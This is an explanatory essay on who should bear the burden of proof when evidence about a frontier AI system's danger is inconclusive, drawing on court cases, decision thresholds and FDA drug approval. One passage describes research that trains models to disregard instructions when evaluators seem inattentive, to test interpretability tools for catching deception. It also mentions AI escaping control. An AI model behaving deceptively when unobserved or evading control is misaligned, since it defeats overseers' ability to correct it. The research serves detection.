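# Burden of proof and the evidence dilemma in stopping frontier AI development

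## What do "burden of proof" and "evidence dilemma" mean here?

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In the debate over stopping frontier AI development, it determines what happens when nobody can show whether a powerful AI system is safe or dangerous. If the developer bears the burden, work cannot proceed until the developer shows that the system is safe. If critics or a government bear it, work continues unless they show that the system is dangerous. The choice matters because of the evidence dilemma, which is that acting before the evidence is clear may lead to useless or harmful measures, while waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprotected.

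Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes them as models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and currently consist mainly of very large neural networks. A neural network learns from examples, and its developers do not write the rules it follows, so they have to test it to find out what it can do and cannot learn this by reading its code.

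### A court case that turned on the burden

*Schaffer v. Weast*, an American case about one child's schooling, is a clear example of how a burden of proof works. Federal law requires school districts to write an individual education plan for each disabled child, and parents who disagree with the plan can ask for a hearing. Brian Schaffer had learning disabilities and a speech-language impairment. His Maryland district offered him a place at either of two middle schools. His parents thought he needed smaller classes and more intensive help, so they enrolled him in a private school and tried to get the district to pay.

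According to the Supreme Court's 2005 opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, an administrative judge found the evidence close after a three-day hearing, held that the parents bore the burden of proof, and ruled for the school district. The appeals court opinion on Wrightslaw, a special-education law site, quotes him as calling the assignment of the burden "critical" to the outcome. A federal court then moved the burden to the district. The same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence in "equipoise", or even balance, and this time ruled for the parents. Higher courts eventually put the burden back on the parents, under the ordinary rule that whoever asks for relief must justify the request.

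Ties of this kind seldom happen in court. In *Advisory on Schaffer v. Weast*, Driscoll (2005), then Massachusetts education commissioner, told the state's school superintendents that perfectly balanced evidence is uncommon. Justice O'Connor made the same point in her opinion for the Supreme Court. Because ties are rare, the burden of proof hardly matters where the law requires only a slight tilt in the evidence, but it does matter where the law requires more.

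### How convincing the proof must be

The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be to meet the burden of proof. Burger (1979), in *Addington v. Texas*, distinguished three standards in American law. In an ordinary dispute about money, the plaintiff needs a "preponderance of the evidence", and the two sides share the risk of error about equally. In a criminal trial, the state must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, so that society bears almost all the risk of error. The third standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, lies between these two, and courts use it in some fraud and deportation cases, for example.

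Frank Addington, whom a Texas court had committed indefinitely to a mental hospital, wanted the criminal standard. The Supreme Court chose the middle one. Burger reasoned that a preponderance of the evidence was too little because the possible injury to a wrongly confined patient was far greater than any possible harm to the state. But he doubted that a state could ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone is both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous. A criminal jury decides whether the accused did a particular thing, whereas a commitment hearing depends on experts' interpretation and on a forecast. Claims about the danger of an AI system are often forecasts too, and if no forecast can meet the standard, the side that carries the burden of proof loses.

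The higher the standard of proof, the more often the outcome depends on who carries the burden. Let *p* be the probability that a system is dangerous, given the available evidence, and let *s* be the probability that the side with the burden must reach. If critics carry the burden, they win a halt only when *p* is at least *s*. If the developer carries it, it may proceed only when 1 − *p* is at least *s*. With *s* barely above one half, the two rules give different results only when the evidence is almost exactly balanced, as it was in Brian Schaffer's case. With *s* at 0.95, they give different results for every *p* between 0.05 and 0.95. (The 0.95 is for illustration; Burger attached no numbers to his three standards.)

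### Who produces the evidence, and who pays

Lawyers also use "burden of proof" for the duty to present evidence, and *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* uses it in this sense. O'Connor quoted a treatise that counts the term among the "slipperiest" in law. A court cannot look for facts itself and must rely on what the parties present, so the rule divides the work of presenting them. A party with this duty loses if no evidence is presented at all. Here "burden of proof" keeps its narrower meaning, the risk of losing when the evidence is inconclusive.

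In *Schaffer*, the parents bore the risk of losing if the evidence was evenly balanced, but Congress had placed much of the work of producing evidence on the school district. The district had to explain its decision in writing, describe the evaluations behind it and let the parents see their child's records. The parents had a right to an independent evaluation and could recover their lawyers' fees if they won. O'Connor relied on these protections when she rejected the argument that the district's better access to the facts should shift the burden. A hearing cost a district roughly $8,000 to $12,000, and she was reluctant to read the law in a way that would lead schools to spend more on litigation.

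An AI law could make the same separation. It could require a government to prove danger before stopping a model, while still requiring the developer to run the tests, pay for them and give outsiders the results.

### The evidence dilemma

The phrase "evidence dilemma" comes from the International AI Safety Reports, surveys of the science that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs them. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, wrote that early measures based on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", but that waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible", for instance if capabilities suddenly advanced.

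Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) changed the definition in the next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They warn that policymakers who act too early risk "ineffective or even harmful interventions", and that ineffective ones may become entrenched, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave societies "vulnerable to potential risks". Early measures are now described as possibly harmful rather than just wasted, and the definition no longer mentions mitigation becoming impossible. The explanation's emphasis also moved from how unpredictable progress is, in the 2025 edition, to how much faster capabilities change than evidence about their effects can be gathered and assessed.

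Each half of the dilemma carries the risk of a different mistake. A false alarm stops or delays a system that would have been safe, while a missed danger lets a dangerous system go ahead. Neither edition recommends a policy, and recognizing the dilemma does not settle which mistake a government should risk. Assigning a burden of proof settles that, at least for cases the evidence leaves open. Bengio noted in 2025 that companies and governments were already building two kinds of framework. Some add safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, which leaves the burden with whoever alleges danger. Others require evidence of safety before a new model is released, which puts the burden on the developer.

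### Four choices in a rule for stopping AI

Any rule for stopping AI has to settle which side must prove its claim, how convincing the proof must be, which act it must cover, and who judges it. "Developers should have to prove that their models are safe" settles only which side must prove its claim.

The choice of side also sets the default, which is whether development goes ahead or waits when neither side has proved its case. Courts usually put the burden on the party that wants to change the status quo, but in AI both sides can claim to be defending it. A developer can say that a halt would interrupt lawful work already under way, while a critic can reply that the new model is the change. The education law in *Schaffer* avoided this problem with a "stay-put" provision, which kept a child in the current placement during a dispute. A rule for AI would need to state its default just as explicitly.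 *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) favours putting the burden on developers because, it argues, they should fully understand the threat from their products before selling them.

A decision to stop can come at several points in a model's development, the earliest being before the main training run, known as pre-training. During pre-training, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Before this run, no finished model exists, so any evidence of danger has to come from earlier models or forecasts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* says that companies may still need to assure safety even before training begins.

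Once a training run has started, the question is whether to continue it. Pre-training is followed by post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, where the developer rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing, so they have repeated chances to stop. Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains increasingly come from post-training. A rule that covered only the start of a large pre-training run would therefore miss much of the growth in capability.

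A company can use a finished model internally before releasing it to customers, or without ever releasing it. Outsiders know little about this internal use. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) observes that developers' models are assessed for danger mainly in the short period before public release, and cites the evaluation group METR's view that this is inadequate because risk arises earlier, during development and internal use. Public release is the last of the points, and it takes two forms. A company can offer a model through its own website or software interface, which lets it withdraw the model later. It can also publish the model's weights, the numerical settings that training produced, but then it cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded, and an order to stop would come too late for those copies.

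The judge of the evidence might be the developer itself, an outside evaluator, a regulator or a court. Most AI risk management was still voluntary when Bengio and colleagues wrote, which in practice lets a company judge its own evidence. A judge outside the company needs legible evidence, meaning evidence that outsiders can check and that persuades people who were not already worried. The term adapts a distinction from *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a November 2025 essay by Wei Dai, who writes about AI risk. He called a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see or understand it, and argued that they are likely to deploy systems despite problems that are illegible to them. Several readers replied that competitive pressure would lead companies to deploy even with legible problems unsolved. If they are right, even evidence that convinces everyone may not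 stop deployment unless someone has both the authority and the will to act on it.

### A test result that settles nothing

A capability test measures whether a model can do a particular thing, including something dangerous. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model helps novices plan a biological attack (the numbers here are invented). It recruits 80 people with no training in biology, gives the model to 40 and only a search engine to the other 40, and asks experts to grade the plans. Ten people with the model (25%) produce a workable plan, compared with six without it (15%), a gain of ten percentage points. The rule in force treats a true gain of 15 points or more as dangerous and sets the standard of proof at 95%.

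With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −7 to +27 points, so the model may help a great deal or not at all. If nothing else is known, the chance that the true gain reaches 15 points is roughly 29%. That is far short of the 95% critics need if they must show danger, and the remaining 71% is also too low if the developer must show safety.

| Who carries the burden | Default | Outcome of the same test | Mistake the rule risks |
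|---|---|---|---|
| Critics or government, to show danger | Development goes ahead | The company releases the model | Missed danger |
| Developer, to show safety | Development waits | The company halts the release | False alarm |

Under a standard of "more likely than not", the 71% would be enough, and the company could release the model whoever carried the burden. A bigger test might also settle the matter. If the two success rates stayed the same, about 340 people in each group would bring the chance of a dangerous gain down to 5%, and the developer would have met its burden. A developer has a strong reason to pay for that test if it can't release the model without it, but much less reason if it is already free to release. Its critics may have neither the money nor access to the model. Even a bigger test would leave some doubt, because performance in tests before release does not reliably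 predict what a model will do in the world.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The developers neither halted nor released the models as they were, but released them with additional safeguards. That choice moves the burden of proof to the claim that the safeguards are strong enough.

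## Who should carry the burden when the evidence is inconclusive?

Whether to stop a system that may or may not be dangerous depends partly on how much each possible mistake would cost. Let *p* again be the probability that the system is dangerous. Let *L* be the loss that stopping would avert if the system is dangerous, and *B* the benefit that stopping would forgo if it is safe. A halt then has an expected gain of *pL* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. Stopping is better when the gain exceeds the cost, which happens when

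*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad (*L* = *B*), the threshold is 50%. If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm (*L* = 99*B*), the threshold is 1%, so a system that is 98% likely to be safe should still be held back.

Only the ratio of *L* to *B* matters here. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, observes that multiplying both sides of a balance by the same factor leaves it unchanged. He is answering lawyers' common argument that high stakes justify a strict standard of proof. In criminal trials, high stakes make it worse to convict the innocent and also worse to acquit the guilty. Similarly, AI's supporters expect enormous benefits and its critics fear enormous harm, so the size of the stakes supports neither side until someone compares the benefits with the harm.

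### Kaplow's economics of proof

Kaplow, a Harvard professor of law and economics, asked what standard of proof would make society as well off as possible. Most of his article concerns penalties for past acts, which work by deterrence, but a separate part deals with licences and permits, where a tribunal decides whether to allow a future act. If the tribunal requires slightly less evidence of harm to refuse permission, it blocks a few more harmful acts and a few more harmless ones. The standard is right when the gain from blocking the extra harmful acts equals the loss from blocking the extra harmless ones. The right standard therefore depends on how many of the proposed acts are harmful, how well the evidence separates them from harmless ones, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

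A rule of "more likely than not" ignores how bad each kind of mistake is, so it is the best rule only if both kinds are equally bad. Kaplow gives the example of a driving test, where an examiner should be surer before passing someone who will drive hazardous substances than before passing an ordinary motorist. Similarly, doctors may suggest a cheap, harmless vitamin to people who probably don't need it, but they reserve a risky cancer treatment for patients who almost certainly do.

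In this analysis, the default matters only for exact ties. Requiring critics to show a danger above 1% stops the same systems as requiring the developer to show at least 99% safety. Under a fixed standard such as 95%, however, the choice of which side must meet it decides many more cases. Requiring critics to show danger at 95% makes sense only where a false alarm is at least 19 times as bad as a missed danger, while requiring the developer to show safety at 95% makes sense where a missed danger is about 19 times as bad as a false alarm. In the invented biology test with 80 novices, where the chance of danger was about 29%, a halt is better if a missed danger is more than about two and a half times as bad as a false alarm.

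### What a clean test result is worth

Suppose that 2% of systems like a new model are dangerous, and that the threshold for stopping is a 1% chance of danger. Without further evidence, the developer has to hold the model back. The developer then runs a test that catches 60% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Among 1,000 such systems, 20 are dangerous and 980 are safe. The test clears 882 of the safe systems and 8 of the dangerous ones. A system that passes therefore has an 8 in 890 chance of being dangerous, or about 0.9%, so if the model passes, the developer can go ahead.

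A test that catches only 30% of dangerous systems would give 14 of them a clean result. A model with a clean result would then have a 14 in 896 chance of being dangerous, or about 1.6%, and would still have to wait. Its developer could truthfully report that it had looked for danger and found none, but it would not have met its burden of proof. The weaker test is useless for this decision because the right choice is to stop regardless of the result.

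The share of systems that are dangerous before testing matters as much as the test. If that share is 2%, a test with this false-alarm rate must catch just over 55% of dangerous systems to bring the share among those that pass down to 1%. If it is 10%, the test must catch about 92%. Kaplow acknowledges that using such starting figures in court is controversial, but argues that ignoring them when deciding on future conduct would do harm, just as it would if a doctor ignored how common a disease is when reading a test.

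The stronger test flags 12 dangerous systems and 98 safe ones, so a flagged system has only an 11% chance of being dangerous. If critics had to show that danger was more likely than not, they would lose even when the test flagged the system. If a 1% chance of danger were enough to justify stopping, a flag would be ample reason to stop, although nearly nine in ten flagged systems are safe.

The catch rate of real tests is unknown, because nobody has a large collection of frontier models known to be dangerous. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) suggest a partial substitute for such a collection, covering one kind of danger, deception. Developers could train some models to follow instructions honestly and others to disregard them when the evaluator seems inattentive. They would then check whether their tools for examining a model's internal workings could tell the two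 kinds apart on inputs where both behave identically. This would give an estimate of the catch rate, though a model that became deceptive by accident might be harder to spot than one trained to deceive.

### When nobody agrees on the probability

The threshold formula needs a value of *p*, and for the worst dangers there is no accepted value. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) report that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. If reasonable estimates run from 0.1% to 20% and the threshold is 1%, the formula can't determine whether the risk exceeds the threshold.

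Who carries the burden matters a great deal in that situation, because a developer carrying it must bring the top of the range below 1%, while critics carrying it must bring the bottom above 1%. Raman and colleagues recommend that governments and companies err on the side of safety, with thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and leave a margin for uncertainty. Taken to its limit, that attitude becomes maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, however improbable that outcome is.

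Wasil and colleagues suggest, purely as illustrations, that a developer might have to keep the risk of a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons below 1 in 100,000, the risk of a widespread loss of control over AI below the same limit, and the risk of an unprecedented concentration of power below 1 in 1,000. In the formula, a threshold of 1 in 100,000 implies that a missed danger is about 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The same paper cites Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who in 2023 put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe from AI at about 10–25%. His estimate covers AI as a whole, not one model, but it is at least 10,000 times the 1 in 100,000 limit.

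Anyone setting a numerical limit also has to state what it is a fraction of. *Taking control* (2023) proposes prohibiting AI development above a certain amount of computing power without affirmative evidence of safety. It describes an American nuclear rule as allowing a chance of less than 0.1% that a reactor raises its neighbours' cancer risk. Wasil and colleagues explain that the nuclear regulator's 0.1% limit for deaths from reactor accidents is a share of other risks that Americans already face, which is a very different requirement. They give no period for their own AI figures, and 1 in 100,000 per year is much looser than 1 in 100,000 over a model's life.

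### The victims of delay

Stopping can also lead to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, many of which a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might cure. He compares building one to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. If people now alive have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400, then launching it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. This is the threshold formula with *B* = 1,360 years and *L* = 40 years. If success added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33%.

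These thresholds are high partly because Bostrom deliberately counts only people who already exist, a choice that no test of a model can settle. Each of these people can lose 40 years and gain 1,360. If the loss includes everyone who might otherwise be born in later centuries, *L* grows enormously and the threshold falls towards zero. Bostrom notes that his earlier work, which did count future people, found that even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely.

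The surgery comparison leaves out consent. A patient accepts the risk for herself and can refuse, but a company that launches a superintelligence accepts the risk for everyone, including people who would refuse. Average life expectancy also doesn't show how the outcomes are distributed. A launch with a 96% risk of extinction raises the average even though everyone will almost certainly die at once.

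The 97% figure also compares launching now with never launching. If the real choice is between now and a few years from now, a halt does only the harm that people suffer in those years. In Bostrom's fuller models, which allow for temporary delay, launching immediately is usually best when the initial risk is low. At higher risks it is better to wait, typically for less than ten years, and for longest when safety research makes slow but steady progress. Bostrom favours moving quickly to high capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, and warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the push for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Haste can harm people alive today, as delay can, and Haggstrom, who is 58, fears that an AI catastrophe may kill him before he reaches 65.

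Bostrom's argument is a good reason to consider what is lost by waiting, as drug regulators have had to do for decades. But it doesn't follow that critics should have to prove danger before developers wait.

### Waiting in order to learn

The formula treats the decision as final. However, a halt can be lifted later, while some releases cannot be undone, so waiting has extra value if better evidence is on its way. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, in separate work the same year, developed this idea for decisions about the natural environment. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a manual on cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that could become farmland, when nobody yet knows whether it contains valuable genetic information. Owners who keep the forest for now can still clear it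 once they know more, but they cannot get it back after clearing it.

The same reasoning applies to an AI model, here with invented numbers. Releasing the model now brings a benefit of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 900 if it is dangerous, so immediate release has a positive expected value only if the chance of danger is below a threshold of 10%. The chance is 5%, which gives immediate release an expected value of 95 − 45 = 50. Waiting a year would reduce the benefit to 90, but by then researchers would know for certain whether the model is dangerous, and would release it only if it is safe. The expected value of waiting is 95% of 90, or 85.5. The developer should therefore wait, even though the chance of danger is below the threshold.

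When waiting brings full knowledge, the formula still works if the loss from the delay replaces *B*. Here that loss is 10, so an immediate release is better than waiting only if *p* is below 10/(10 + 900), or about 1.1%. A temporary halt therefore needs much weaker evidence of danger than a permanent one, provided that it produces knowledge. If researchers learned nothing during the year and released the model anyway, waiting would be worth only 40.5, and releasing it at once would be better. The OECD chapter also notes that delay gains nothing if the ignorance will remain, and adds that waiting can itself do irreversible damage, as it may with global warming.

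Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish knowledge that arrives whether or not a project goes ahead from knowledge that only the project can produce. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether an offshore field is worth developing. This strengthens the case for some drilling but does not justify developing the whole field, because a few wells may be enough to find out. They thought that for most environmental decisions research could supply the answer without any development.

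Economists disagree about which case is typical for AI. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that if regulators learn about harms only from real use, faster adoption is generally better because the harms come to light sooner. The examples in Economic Policy's summary of his work, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, include misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also assume that society learns over time, but find that adoption should be gradual. In their model, if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

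Gans's argument works best for harms that society can notice and correct. Releasing a model would also reveal whether it helps terrorists or escapes human control, but perhaps too late to be useful. A limited release that the company can withdraw fits his reasoning far better than publishing the model's weights.

### Information, profit and imposed risk

Developers know more about their systems than anyone else, and outside testers usually have less money, expertise and access. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) conclude that developers should carry the burden of proof. They write that tests sometimes reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model that lacks an ability in one test may show it in a slightly different setting or after further training. They therefore refuse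 to treat powerful systems as "safe unless proven unsafe". They also doubt that governments can quickly build the expertise to test these systems reliably themselves.

A sceptic can answer that the law can make one side share its information without making it lose every unclear case, as in *Schaffer*. The *Science* paper itself calls for giving outside auditors on-site access to models and their internals from the start of development. But disclosure only covers existing evidence, and auditors cannot demand the results of a test that the developer had no reason to run.

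Another argument is that the developer keeps much of the profit from a successful system, while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies left to themselves adopt a technology inefficiently when they do not bear all the damage it causes. One remedy is strict liability, which requires no proof in advance and makes developers pay for any harm their systems cause, whether or not they were careless. According to an argument published by LawAI, a legal research institute, building a frontier system should still be profitable under strict liability if the system can be expected to do more good than harm.

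Strict liability suits harms that a company can afford to pay for. A company worth $1 trillion that risks causing $10 trillion of damage can lose at most a tenth of that amount, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no functioning court to sue in. Proof before the event matters most in such cases. Bengio and colleagues propose liability in addition to a burden of proof on developers.

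Monetary estimates also leave out the moral argument that most people exposed to the risk never agreed to it. But patients who miss a cure because of a halt didn't agree to that either. The strength of the argument therefore depends largely on whether causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. The threshold formula treats the two alike, so anyone who thinks causing a death is worse should give *L* extra weight, which lowers the threshold and favours placing the burden on developers.

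### Can anyone meet the burden?

No developer can prove that a general-purpose system will never do serious harm, so requiring certainty amounts to a ban, and those who support that requirement should defend it as one. Most people who would place the burden on developers ask for less. Wasil and colleagues want evidence that risks stay below limits set by a regulator. Bengio and colleagues want developers to present safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

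But a standard short of certainty may still be out of reach. Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024 that research into how AI models work internally had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. They also knew of no way to guarantee that a powerful model reports its beliefs accurately. If they were right, a limit of 1 in 100,000 on the chance of losing control would have stopped any system with a plausible way to escape control.

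The best answer, which Bengio and colleagues give, is that the developer's burden should grow with the system's abilities. It is easier to show that a weak system is safe, because it may be unable to do the harm, so its developer could meet the burden with fairly simple tests. The rule would become restrictive only as models became more capable. People who expect slow progress can accept it, since they think it will seldom stop anything.

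A regulator might also accept poor substitutes for safety. It might demand thousands of pages of documents that only large companies can afford to prepare, or require a narrow, easily tested property, such as never producing a racial slur. Either would raise the cost of development without necessarily making a catastrophe less likely. This is a serious objection to a badly chosen standard, but a weaker reason to put the burden on critics, who cannot prove what a future model will do either and have less information than developers.

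### Rival companies and states

A halt may achieve little if someone else builds the same system. In the formula, *L* is the loss that stopping would avert, so it shrinks if a rival would cause the same harm anyway. When *L* = 99*B*, the threshold is 1%. If nine-tenths of that loss would happen regardless, the threshold rises to about 9%. But the rival's system may also provide the same benefits. If it replaces nine-tenths of those too, *B* shrinks by the same factor and the threshold returns to 1%.

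So the argument works only if the rival is less careful or its lead would itself be harmful. If the rival is reckless enough, stopping the more careful developer increases the total danger, and a halt is wrong however dangerous that developer's system is. But every competitor can call itself the careful one. A company that relies on this argument is making a claim about its own safety and its rivals', and that claim needs evidence too.

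Competition between companies in the same country is a reason to put the same burden on all of them. Bengio and colleagues warn that without breakthroughs in safety research, developers must either risk creating unsafe systems or fall behind competitors who accept more risk. A national law would remove that disadvantage among domestic companies, but it could not bind foreign rivals.

A country with a lead can still delay somewhat without falling behind. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader's progress stopped. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, uses these figures in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* and asks what safety research could achieve if no advance were delayed by more than a year.

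In his scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control over AI. Under his policy, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research for a period. It then resumes development at the original pace, with capacity left over for safety because computing power has grown in the meantime. If safety research is productive enough, a version of this policy cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as his scenario assumes, no policy can meet both the deadline and his monthly limit on risk.

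Nobody has measured that productivity, as Gan stresses, and his other figures are the forecasters' judgments. His model also leaves out how a rival might react. Still, it makes the dispute about rivals more precise, because it shows that whether a year's lead is worth using for safety depends on how much researchers can do in that year. Slowing down also leaves more months in which existing models can do harm.

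### The freedom to innovate

In most industries, people may try new things without first asking permission. Supporters call this permissionless innovation, a phrase that the policy analyst Adam Thierer helped to popularise. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in an article for the Carnegie Endowment, describe a version of this position applied to AI, whose advocates want to regulate how people use AI and leave developers free to experiment without burdensome licences or technical standards. Advocates of regulating the models themselves reply that their approach would place the work of compliance on developers and give everyone else more freedom to use AI.

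History gives some support to allowing development by default. Most inventions turned out to be worth having, and requiring proof of safety before each one would have stifled many of them. This record matters because, on Kaplow's analysis, a regulator should need more evidence to refuse an application when harmful applications are rarer. He also notes that the prospect of refusal affects investment long before anyone applies. A drug company may never begin research if it doubts it will win approval, and an AI company might likewise abandon a safe project along with the dangerous ones.

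The risk of political abuse is another reason for caution. Kaplow argues that a high standard of proof can be especially valuable where a government might use the law against its opponents. He is discussing punishment, but a power to stop AI projects could also be abused. A government could delay a company it disliked by declaring the evidence insufficient, without having to show that anything was wrong. Published standards and a right of appeal would reduce that danger under either rule.

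The historical record, however, is a poor guide to a technology that might cause irreversible harm on a global scale. Societies made many inventions safer by correcting mistakes after accidents, which is possible only if people survive the accidents. Not every industry has been free of prior checks, either. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of the *Science* paper, complained in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) that "There are more regulations on sandwich shops than there are on AI companies."

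### AI in general and one system in particular

Defenders of free innovation also object that the case for a special burden on AI developers looks circular. Proponents justify the burden by saying that AI is dangerous, but the burden is supposed to help settle whether AI is dangerous.

Assigning the burden of proof stops being circular if the two sides have to prove different things. Critics would first have to show that a class of systems, such as those above a certain level of capability or computing power, could plausibly cause catastrophic harm. Each developer would then have to show that its own system is safe enough. Critics could support their claim with evidence of what such systems can do, experiments, and an account of how the harm would come about, without showing that any particular model will cause it. If missing a real danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a 1% chance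 that the danger is real is enough to shift the burden. That estimate has to be well supported, because otherwise anyone could stop a technology by imagining a disaster.

This arrangement combines the best arguments from both sides. It keeps freedom as the default for ordinary software and low-risk research, which Bengio and colleagues also want to protect, and it requires the company that knows most about a frontier model to test it. It also separates a licensing rule from a general pause. Under a licensing rule, a developer can proceed by showing that its own model is safe enough. A general pause may last until somebody shows that the current way of building frontier AI can be safe at all, which no company can do just by testing its own model.

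## What does drug approval show about making developers prove safety?

American drug law already divides the burden of proof in roughly this way. Congress decided that new drugs as a class need checking before sale, and each manufacturer must show that its own drug is safe and effective. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges the evidence. Drug approval is the best-known example of approval regulation, in which a company may not sell a product until a government body has accepted the company's tests.

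### The gates a drug must pass

A company first tests a possible drug in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the company must send the FDA the animal results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trials. Dabrowska and Thaul (2018), in *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, explain that the trials may begin if the agency does not object within 30 days. To stop a trial, the agency must impose a "clinical hold", which FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, describes as rare. Grounds for a hold include unreasonable risk to the volunteers and too little information from the company about the risks, so the agency can stop a trial without anyone showing that the drug is dangerous.

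Human trials usually have three phases. Phase 1 gives the drug to 20 to 100 people for several months to find out how much the body tolerates. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients, lasts up to two years, and looks for side effects and early signs of benefit. Phase 3 tests whether the drug helps, with 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs get through the first phase, 33% through the second and 25–30% through the third. Multiplied together, these rates mean that 6–7% of drugs entering human trials get through all three phases.

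Even the largest of these trials can miss a rare harm. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has a 74% chance of including no cases.

The company then applies for approval. The FDA inspects factories and analyses samples, but FDA's *Development & Approval Process* states that its drug centre "doesn't actually test drugs itself". The centre judges the company's evidence, usually in about ten months, or six for priority drugs. If the application fails, the company receives a letter listing the deficiencies and may supply more evidence or ask for a hearing.

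To win approval, the company must provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The statute defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug will have its claimed effect. The company must also show that the drug is safe. FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) explains that all drugs have adverse effects, so a drug is considered safe if its benefits outweigh its risks when people use it as the label directs. A riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit.

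After approval, the default reverses, and the drug stays on sale unless the FDA acts. The agency can demand new warnings, restrict distribution, require further studies or remove the drug from the market, and manufacturers must report harmful reactions. But companies often fail to finish the studies they owe, and they have much less to gain from another test once they have approval. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a survey of drugs approved in 2008, which found that their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments (31%) five years later.

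| Stage | Who must show what | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for human trials | The company supplies animal data and a plan, and the FDA needs a ground to object | The trial begins after 30 days |
| Three trial phases | The company gathers evidence on dose, side effects and benefit, and reports serious harm | Trials continue unless the FDA imposes a hold |
| Approval | The company shows that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks | The drug stays off the market |
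| After approval | The company reports harm and completes required studies, and the FDA decides whether to act | The drug stays on sale |

### One trial or two

Regulators can greatly change the standard of proof without moving the burden. For decades the FDA generally asked for two convincing Phase 3 trials, though it made many exceptions. In February 2026 its leaders announced that the new default would be one trial supported by other confirmatory evidence, and draft guidance followed in June. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's summary, suggests that the FDA might now have to justify asking for a second trial. The practical change may be modest, since BioPharma Dive notes that many recent drugs had already reached the market with a single pivotal trial because of changes Congress made in 1997.

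In an invented example, 1,000 drugs reach their final trial and only 100 of them work. The trial passes 90% of the drugs that work and 2.5% of those that don't, a common limit on false passes in drug testing. So 90 good drugs and about 22 useless ones pass, which means one success in five is false. If each drug had to pass two such trials, 81 good drugs would get through and probably no more than one useless one. But if half of the 1,000 drugs worked, a single trial would keep false successes below 3% of all the drugs that passed.

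This is why the appropriate error limit in the draft guidance depends on how likely it seemed, before the trial, that the drug would work. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA warns that a 2.5% limit may be too lax for a drug that seemed unlikely to work, but it might accept a weaker result for a drug that earlier evidence strongly supports.

### How the burden moved to manufacturers

The first federal drug law, in 1906, banned adulterated and mislabelled drugs but required no proof before sale, so the government could act against a bad drug only after it was on the market. A 1938 law required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it, although the FDA had at most 180 days to block it. Amendments in 1962 removed that time limit, required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked, and let the FDA change or stop human trials.

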